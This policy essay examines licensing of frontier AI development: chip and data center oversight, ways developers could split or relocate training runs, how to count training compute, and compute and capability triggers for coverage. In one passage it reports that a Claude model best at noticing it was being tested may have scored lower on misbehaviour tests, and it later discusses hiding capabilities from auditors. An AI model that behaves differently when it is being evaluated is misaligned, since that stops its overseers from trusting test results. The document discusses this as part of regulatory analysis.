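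After the chips arrive, auditors would receive regular usage reports with customers' names removed. Belfield mentions that an auditor could check these reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run. But the auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, and an expensive chip ought to be busy most of the time, so this check would help only if the auditor could compare the answers with the operator's reports.

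Controlling supply gives the government little power over chips it has already let through. A company could accept oversight, fill its data centers and then stop cooperating. It would have trouble buying the next generation of chips, but it could keep training with the ones it had. Egan and Heim make a similar point in favor of cloud access, noting that a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment but a seller cannot recall one it has shipped.

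### Splitting a run

The start-up could also avoid the 10^26 threshold by renting its 25,000 chips from three cloud companies in turn, for 40 days each, and copying the partly trained model from one provider to the next. Each provider would see about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, but the total would still be 1.04 × 10^26.

Bank customers do the same thing when they split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime, and an AI law could do the same. Heim and colleagues also recommend that providers record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation used, because a high speed can reveal part of a larger run. In this example, a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would miss the start-up, but one of 10^19 FLOP/s would flag it at the first provider.

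Providers could catch more of these cases by comparing their records. Antitrust law may restrict this, because competitors would be exchanging details about their customers. Egan and Heim ask the government to clarify what the law allows. The regulator could avoid much of the problem by collecting the reports itself and adding up each customer's total.

Heim and colleagues are fairly confident that large-scale splitting is impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last one. If the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much computing power. This is a good argument for a developer attempting a full jump in scale, but it does not apply to the start-up, which exceeds the threshold by only 4 percent and can get under it by using two providers.

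Training in several places at the same time is harder, because the chips normally have to exchange updates after every small step. Large companies do it over fast private connections. Google used several data centers to train its largest Gemini model in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system. A company that owns all the sites can easily see the whole run, but a license for a single building would not cover it. Neither would Biden's order, which counted only machines in the same data center. A law that licenses facilities should count all of an operator's connected sites together.

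Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers on three continents. The run showed that independent sites can train a useful model together, but at roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one 1,700th of 10^26, it was very far from the frontier. The methods have had two years to improve, so a regulator should not assume that large runs will always need one large site.

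### Computing abroad

A developer that cannot get a license at home may be able to rent chips in another country. The November 2026 rule covers the reverse case, in which a company from a restricted country rents American chips abroad. It would not stop an American start-up from training an unlicensed model in Norway, for example. To prevent that, Congress would have to license the developer wherever it trains, or persuade other governments to adopt similar rules.

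Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive cloud business to countries with weaker ones. They discuss a "club" of countries that share access to advanced chips and apply the same checks. Belfield develops a version modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

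These plans depend on the United States and its partners continuing to control the supply of the best chips. They also give other countries a reason to develop their own chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services partly for this reason. When a Chinese company rents American chips, the American provider can see the company and limit how much it uses. If the company cannot rent them, it will put more effort into alternatives that American officials cannot see.

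### Smaller jobs after the first large run

Much of a model's capability now comes from post-training, which is harder to regulate by licensing data centers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task. This work looks a lot like serving ordinary users, and many separate computers can share it. In 2025, Prime Intellect spread it across volunteers' machines around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

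A provider that expects a training run to involve tens of thousands of tightly connected chips could mistake other training for a chatbot serving many users. Heim and colleagues rate providers as good at recognizing large first-stage training runs and large-scale use of finished models. They make no such claim about fine-tuning and other later stages, which are usually much smaller.

Running a finished model is even harder to control by licensing data centers. Microsoft itself notes that it does not require the same specialized infrastructure as training. A company that has stolen a model's weights can run a few copies on a small cluster that no reasonable licensing law would cover. It needs a large cluster only if it wants to serve millions of people or run thousands of agents at once. Data center licenses are therefore much better at limiting the scale of misuse than at preventing it.

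### Can anyone enforce it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this approach will fail. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that malicious developers will ignore a licensing law, so the government will have to monitor data centers to find them. As training gets cheaper, it will have to monitor smaller and smaller customers, and the surveillance will become "increasingly draconian". They expect licensing to provide a few years' delay at most, while concentrating the industry in a handful of companies.

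They point out that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, which was trained on only 384 chips over two months, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

Belfield replies that frontier training is a different kind of activity. He expected the largest runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. By 2030, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. No one could hide a site like that, and only a few companies could pay for it. A regulator would have to watch five to ten large companies, each making one or two such runs a year.

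The available figures on large clusters mostly support him. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the sample, and about 75 percent of it was in the United States. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The largest machine, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips. A site of that size needs a power supply that the local utility and nearby residents will certainly know about.

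Both sides could be right, because Belfield is talking about the first company to reach a new capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about everyone who reaches it later. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 44-fold, as it did for image classifiers over seven years, a later developer could get the same capability with about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 760 chips could perform in about three months. If Ball is right that capabilities become ten times cheaper each year, the same drop would take about 20 months.

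At that point, officials could lower the threshold and start checking thousands of ordinary customers, or keep it and leave copies trained with less compute unchecked. Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing could gain a few years, which might still be valuable if governments and companies used them to limit the harm from such copies by fixing software flaws or improving disease surveillance.

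## Training compute as the trigger for coverage

The threshold for coverage is usually an amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, also in force, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. President Biden's order used 10^26 FLOP until its repeal. None of these laws requires a license, but a licensing law could use the same trigger.

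### Why legislators chose compute

A law that requires permission before training needs a trigger that a company can check before training. Training compute meets this requirement because the developer has to decide how large the run will be before it can book the chips, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders can also check the compute figure against chip orders and electricity bills. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists both points among the main advantages of using compute, along with the ability to spare small developers by setting a high threshold.

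Compute also used to be a good guide to what a model could do. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its developer adds compute and data. In the original measurements, published in 2020, ten times as much compute reduced the error by about a tenth. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that regulators could therefore use what went into the next model to forecast roughly how good it would be. They could then concentrate on the few companies able to afford the largest runs.

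Jared Kaplan, the 2020 paper's lead author, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In December 2026 he published some of the best evidence that the link between compute and capability has weakened.

### Estimating a run before it starts

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more per parameter to calculate how each parameter should change, which brings the total to six.

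Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's line and a little over a third of the way to the American one.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula should count only the parameters used per token, because the chips perform no operations for the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion gives the correct estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, while using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

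A developer can also estimate training compute from chip-hours and utilization, as a cloud provider would. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow an error of up to 30 percent in the developer's estimate. That margin is reasonable for a figure calculated in advance, but it means a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25.

### What belongs in the count

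The formula covers a single training run from start to finish, but frontier developers don't build models that way. A recital to the AI Act says the total should include compute used for work intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining (the first large run), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, notes that SB 53's total also includes fine-tuning. These rules still leave many harder cases unresolved.

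Post-training compute is hard to count because reinforcement learning involves both generating attempts at a task and adjusting the weights based on them. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on half of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training takes another 1.2 × 10^25. A company that counts only the weight adjustments leaves out 40 percent of the compute.

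Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that another can learn from it. Writing 5 trillion tokens with the same large model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model's training compute therefore leaves out most of the computation used to produce it.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, raises the same problem. Casper and his co-authors cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning, and they consider this misleading. Correcting it is awkward because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so an official who added the two models' full costs together would count the same pretraining run twice.

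A compute threshold also raises the question of whether to count discarded runs. If a developer trains three versions of a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best, the released version took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the whole project took 1.2 × 10^26. The same question arises on a smaller scale when a run crashes and the developer repeats some of the work from a saved copy.

With continual learning, a model's total training compute keeps growing. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and then 3 × 10^24 a month to update it, the total crosses the 10^26 licensing threshold in the seventh month. The seventh version would then need a license, even though it may hardly differ from the sixth, which did not need one.

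Models that help design other models may be the hardest case. Suppose AI agents run 20,000 experiments at 10^21 FLOP each to find a better training method, and the company then uses that method in a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the experiments adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. But if the company uses the method for four models and divides the experiments' compute equally among them, each model's share is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and this model stays below the threshold at 9.5 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity about basic research is inevitable.

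### One model on both sides of the line

The two main approaches to counting training compute come from groups with different interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance in 2024 that would count only the end-to-end training of the model. It would leave out discarded branches and recomputation, which means repeating some calculations during a run to save memory. Casper and his co-authors, who include a member of the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, would count all the compute the developer used on the project. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as filtering abusive images out of the data, to avoid discouraging it.

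This is how the two approaches might treat an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens:

| Activity | FLOP | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, by the 6ND formula | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation to save memory | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data with an older model | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
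| Two abandoned branches | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Safety testing and filtering | 0.1 × 10^25 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **7.5 × 10^25** | **1.07 × 10^26** |

Both ways of counting are defensible, but if the license requirement were set at 10^26 operations, the developer would need a license to train this model only under the broad count.

The broad count is harder to game, which matters a great deal once a license depends on the result. Under the narrow count, a company close to the line could move work out of the final run and into data generation. But the broad count gives up much of what made compute attractive as a trigger. The invented developer crosses 10^26 only because it abandoned two branches, which it could hardly have predicted when it started. SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, directs the California Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple,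 that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The narrow count does better on at least the first two.

A licensing law could use the broad count and make companies apply for permits early, for instance when their planned total reaches half the threshold. Some would apply unnecessarily, but that seems better than discovering halfway through a training run that it has become illegal.

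Casper and his co-authors also propose itemized reports that an auditor can check, and a separate threshold for spending. Spending doesn't always track compute, since paying people to write data is expensive but takes almost no computation, whereas machine-generated data is cheap and takes a lot. They would exempt openly available models and datasets that a developer got free from someone else, but not material the developer had itself released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its count.

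### What the thresholds cover now

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and considerably less for many of them. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training.

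*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), also reports from the same article that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its internal research.

Anthropic's disclosure supports its own case for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which it has been making since June 2026, and outsiders can't check the numbers. Still, the company was telling regulators that some of its best products fall below the threshold in the main American laws, and it seems unlikely to have invented that.

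According to the National Law Review, SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. If Anthropic has trained one model above that threshold, the law covers the company, but Anthropic needn't publish a transparency report for a model below it, however capable. The law would not cover a rival that kept every training run below 10^26 operations. Under a licensing law with the same trigger, that rival could train and release models at the frontier of capability without a license.

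Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had warned of the opposite problem, that more and more models might cross the threshold as computing got cheaper, bringing in companies the law was never meant to cover. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The projection mentioned earlier, of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027, also suggests that more models will cross the threshold.

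These forecasts are hard to check because developers rarely publish a model's training compute. The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, but it had to estimate many of the figures. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Opus 4. After Kaplan's article, he thought several models in the Opus 4 series were probably below 10^26, so his guess may have been more than three times too high.

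An error of that size matters much more for the American threshold of 10^26 than for the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the true figure is 8 × 10^25, the model falls below the American threshold but is still far above the EU's. So the forecasts for the EU's threshold could be about right, while those for the American one look too high, at least for Anthropic. xAI probably raises the count. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, though evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A compute trigger is more likely to cover the company with the less efficient training method.

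A fixed compute threshold can cover a growing number of ordinary models, as Orrick worried, while missing some of the best. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the 10^26 threshold even though American government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warned that better algorithms could put riskier models below the threshold.

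### How quickly a threshold decays

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took C₀ operations takes C₀ / g^t after t years.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that g is about six. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single method at several sizes. In those families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained about 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute explained. The estimate of g is the exponential of 0.297/0.168.

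A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months.

The estimate is shaky, as Ho and colleagues admit. The oldest Llama family implies a 5-fold improvement, the next 4-fold and the newest 20-fold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of 3-fold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a guess of 4.5-fold after allowing for reinforcement learning.

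| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4.5 times | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 18 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate here, a threshold would be out of date in about the time it takes to pass a law and set up an agency.

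The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for an even higher rate for developers catching up with an existing model. One commenter objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods and were therefore easy to improve on. That is a fair criticism of 60 as a general rate, but regulators also have to worry about inefficient models, because if a dangerous capability first appears in one, other developers may be able to match it with far less compute within months.

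Some of the measured improvement may also come from how compute is counted. Ho and colleagues counted only the compute of the final training run and excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute would distort the result. When a developer shifts compute from the final run to generating synthetic data, that run appears more efficient even if the project as a whole is not. A threshold based on the broad count should therefore decay somewhat more slowly.

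### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Caputo argued in January 2025 that laws based on compute relied on a pattern that was ending. Developers seemed to be running out of good training text, returns from larger pretraining runs were reportedly disappointing, and new "reasoning" models were improving by other means. He thought the EU's wording on cumulative training compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover the new source of capability.

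The figures in Kaplan's article support his claim about reasoning models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out, had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet shared a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

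Loss and compute are different measures, and a law that counts reinforcement learning would include some of what made o3 better. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can evidently add much more capability than one used for pretraining, and a FLOP threshold counts them equally. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

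Caputo was less right about pretraining, which did not stall. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026, and its strongest internal model had reached 0.225 by November. This does little to support a compute trigger, though, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

Counting only pretraining compute would also give laboratories a reason to build smaller base models and use much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining loss would push them the same way, and he suspects the result would be less safe because heavier reinforcement learning amplifies any badly designed reward. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan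 calls this preliminary, and the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

No training threshold covers inference compute. Our 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the operator lets it reason for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise have failed, but its training total stays the same.

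Legislators could also count inference compute, but the total would then mostly reflect how much a model is used. If customers use a trillion tokens a day, the model needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes its pretraining total of 3.6 × 10^25 after 45 days. A mediocre chatbot with many users would need a license, while a dangerous model that one company ran only for its own researchers might not. Inference also happens after training, so counting it cannot help regulators decide whether to permit training.

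Frontier AI still takes enormous computing resources, but a law that counts each training run separately will miss most of them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or less than 2 percent of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest serves customers, but a lot goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

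### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds answer much of this criticism by saying they meant compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in 2024, in the paper Casper and his co-authors draw on for the advantages of compute. A model above the threshold gets tested, and if it turns out to be harmless, the regulator can leave it alone. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Grok 4 used more compute than better models, because an unnecessary examination does little harm.

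The argument works for a filter that flags too many models, but not for one that misses the models it was built to find, and the 2026 evidence is about misses. If some of Anthropic's frontier models fall below 10^26, a filter at that level would exclude them from examination, so later tests could not catch them.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would help for a while. Suppose a worrying capability first took exactly 10^26 FLOP in December 2025, and the compute needed fell sixfold a year. It would now take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which only the lower threshold would cover. By about March 2027, it would fall below that threshold too.

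Regulators may have longer with the most capable models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods have made training about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take around 10^26. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year from the original figure, an equivalent model would take less than 10^26 operations after about seven months and less than 10^25 after nearly two years. These are one outsider's guesses, and his guess about Opus was too high, but they show why a compute filter can still work for a capability that has only just appeared in a model trained with a very large amount of compute.

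Training compute also remains an excellent way to exclude models from coverage. A low threshold can exempt a hospital's program for reading scans, and thousands of similar projects, without anyone testing them. Compute is much less useful for ranking the models near the top, where a threefold difference in compute can matter less than a good training method.

The right compute threshold also depends on what the law requires of developers above it. If they only have to file a form, the threshold can be very low, since an unnecessary filing takes an afternoon. If they need a license and may wait months for it, covering a model by mistake is expensive, and legislators will want a high threshold to protect smaller companies. But developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A sensible law would probably use a low compute threshold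 only for reporting, and decide who needs a license by some other test, such as what the model can do.

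## Dangerous or advanced capabilities as the trigger

A capability trigger covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Legislators can define the trigger by a score on named tests, a description of a dangerous ability, or a comparison with the best existing models. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 legislative proposal uses all three to decide which models are "high-concern" and need permits.

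### A score of 80 percent

The draft's monthly tests would initially apply to models with a final training run of at least 10^24 FLOP. A score of 80 percent on any listed benchmark would halt training and move the model into the high-concern tier. The developer would also have to register the model's final benchmark scores before training starts, a requirement Mowshowitz finds weird, though CAIP presumably meant a forecast of the scores.

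A developer can anticipate this kind of trigger. If its model scores 68 percent in March and 75 percent in April, it knows it may need a permit by May. But the law has to specify the test conditions as well as the score. A model might answer 76 percent of the questions correctly on its own and 84 percent when it can write and run code. Both results would be valid, but only the second would exceed the threshold.

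A bigger problem is that models soon master tests that seemed hard when researchers wrote them. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which developers have reported these scores:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 77% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 88% |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (open-weight) | 81% |
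| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92% |

When CAIP published its draft in April 2024, a trigger of 80 percent on this test would have covered no model. Eight months later it would have covered o3, one of the strongest models at the time, and five months after that it would also have covered a model anyone could download. Legislators who write a fixed score into a statute should expect it to distinguish frontier models for about a year.

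A license threshold based on a test score can be raised only so far, because the test has a maximum score. Above 90 percent, two models may differ by only a handful of questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. Harder tests also reach their limits. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. A law that required a license above 40 hours could not have relied on that test.

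### Six precursor traits

A law can instead describe the ability that worries legislators and let officials choose the test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes this approach. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.

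Bernie Sanders' superintelligence bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of the term, which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Of the six the bill lists, the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

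Reason, which opposes the bill, has found a real problem with its wording. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models now on sale, which the sponsors may accept. The same list of capabilities would have a milder effect in a licensing law, where it would require every frontier laboratory to get a license immediately.

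A licensing trigger that describes a dangerous capability will stay useful longer than one based on a benchmark score. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in five years, even if the benchmarks have changed. But someone still has to decide whether a particular model fits the description, and people can disagree about what words such as "greatly" mean.

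METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest outsiders have come to testing for the bill's first trait. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is a matter of opinion. The public can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A licensing agency would need a legal right to see that evidence.

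Developers can measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 9 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10 to 18 percent, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. A law that covers models giving "substantial help" should state how large an increase matters and how many people the test needs.

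A capability trigger also has to specify how reliable the ability must be. According to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. One success in ten is enough to worry about because a hacker can usually try again. The same success rate would be less worrying in a model that designs pathogens if the user couldn't tell which of ten designs would work.

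### As capable as today's best models

The American government's framework for frontier models apparently uses a comparison, though it is hard to be sure. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized the framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The June 2 executive order that called for the framework is public and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

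The think tank describes "covered frontier models" as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. The British government used the same wording for its 2023 AI safety summit, so the administration's own definition may differ. Outsiders do not know which tests officials use, or how close to the best a model has to be to count as covered. This uncertainty matters because the administration already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

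Read literally, "match or exceed" covers very few models. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 but scored 5.5 points lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it would have fallen outside the definition. A margin easily fixes this, since a law covering every model within ten points of the best would include both.

The meaning of "today" is harder to fix. If it means the day the law passes, the threshold stays the same and ordinary models eventually exceed it. If it moves with the frontier, a model is no longer covered once better ones appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed. So a moving comparison suits dangers that no one has identified yet, since these will probably appear first in the best models. A description of the dangerous capability works better for dangers that officials already understand.

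The comparison is also complicated because laboratories use some of the most advanced models internally without releasing them. A developer can't know whether its own model matches a rival's secret one, so an official with access to every laboratory would have to tell the developer.

### Finding out too late

All three triggers come too late to determine whether a developer needs a license to train. If a monthly test reveals a dangerous ability in the third month of a run, the developer already has weights with that ability and has spent most of the money. The regulator can still stop the rest of the run and order better security.

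One possible solution is to forecast the capability from smaller models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported predicting the model's pretraining loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the results on some programming problems. Other skills were harder to predict, and on one reasoning task GPT-4 reversed a trend of larger models scoring worse.

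Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and expected further "transformative capabilities" once loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.7. But he added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A regulator could use such a forecast to decide when to examine a model closely, but not to predict whether the model will be able to design a virus.

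Even the trend in pretraining loss can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.05 would take 27 months at the old pace but takes less than four at the new one. A forecast made from the old trend at the end of 2025 would have greatly overestimated how much time officials had.

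Another fix is to test the model at checkpoints during training, as CAIP's draft would require every month. Monthly tests are simple to schedule, but a larger cluster gets through more training between them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied its tests partly to effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and required one at every fourfold increase. Checkpoint tests can also be falsely reassuring, because a half-trained model does badly on many tasks that it will manage easily after reinforcement learning. Testers therefore need to give each checkpoint some quick post-training first.

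A third possibility is provisional coverage. The law would treat a large new training run as covered from the first day and release the developer from its duties if the finished model proves harmless. This seems reasonable if the duties are mostly to protect the weights and test regularly, which a careful developer would do anyway, but it would be unfair if they included a six-month wait for approval.

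Officials could also look at a company's current model. If it can do much of the work of building its successor, that is a good reason to review the next training run before it begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily did something like this in late November, when it delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. The method doesn't work for a newcomer with no previous model, and it could miss a sudden jump in capabilities.

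### Reasons not to look

A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to find out what their models can do. Under CAIP's rule, each company runs the monthly test itself. A company that tests carefully and gets 81 percent has to halt an expensive run, while one that tests badly and gets 78 percent can continue.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a similar weakness in limits on pretraining loss. They point out that a model that can never produce the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, so auditors would need to read the training code and data. They might also need to do "elicitation", an extra training pass to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still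 favor the limit because they expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and improve the rule.

The same precautions would help with tests of dangerous abilities. An outside tester could run the tests with good tools and a guaranteed minimum amount of time, and the law could treat a model with a missing result as having the ability. The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence usefully includes systems that "can easily be modified" to show the relevant capabilities, so a developer could not escape the definition by leaving them dormant.

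Reason also objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That is harsh for a ban with such vague terms. But if penalties apply only to developers who know what their model can do, developers are legally safest not finding out. A recklessness standard could cover an executive who suspected a dangerous ability and cancelled the test for it.

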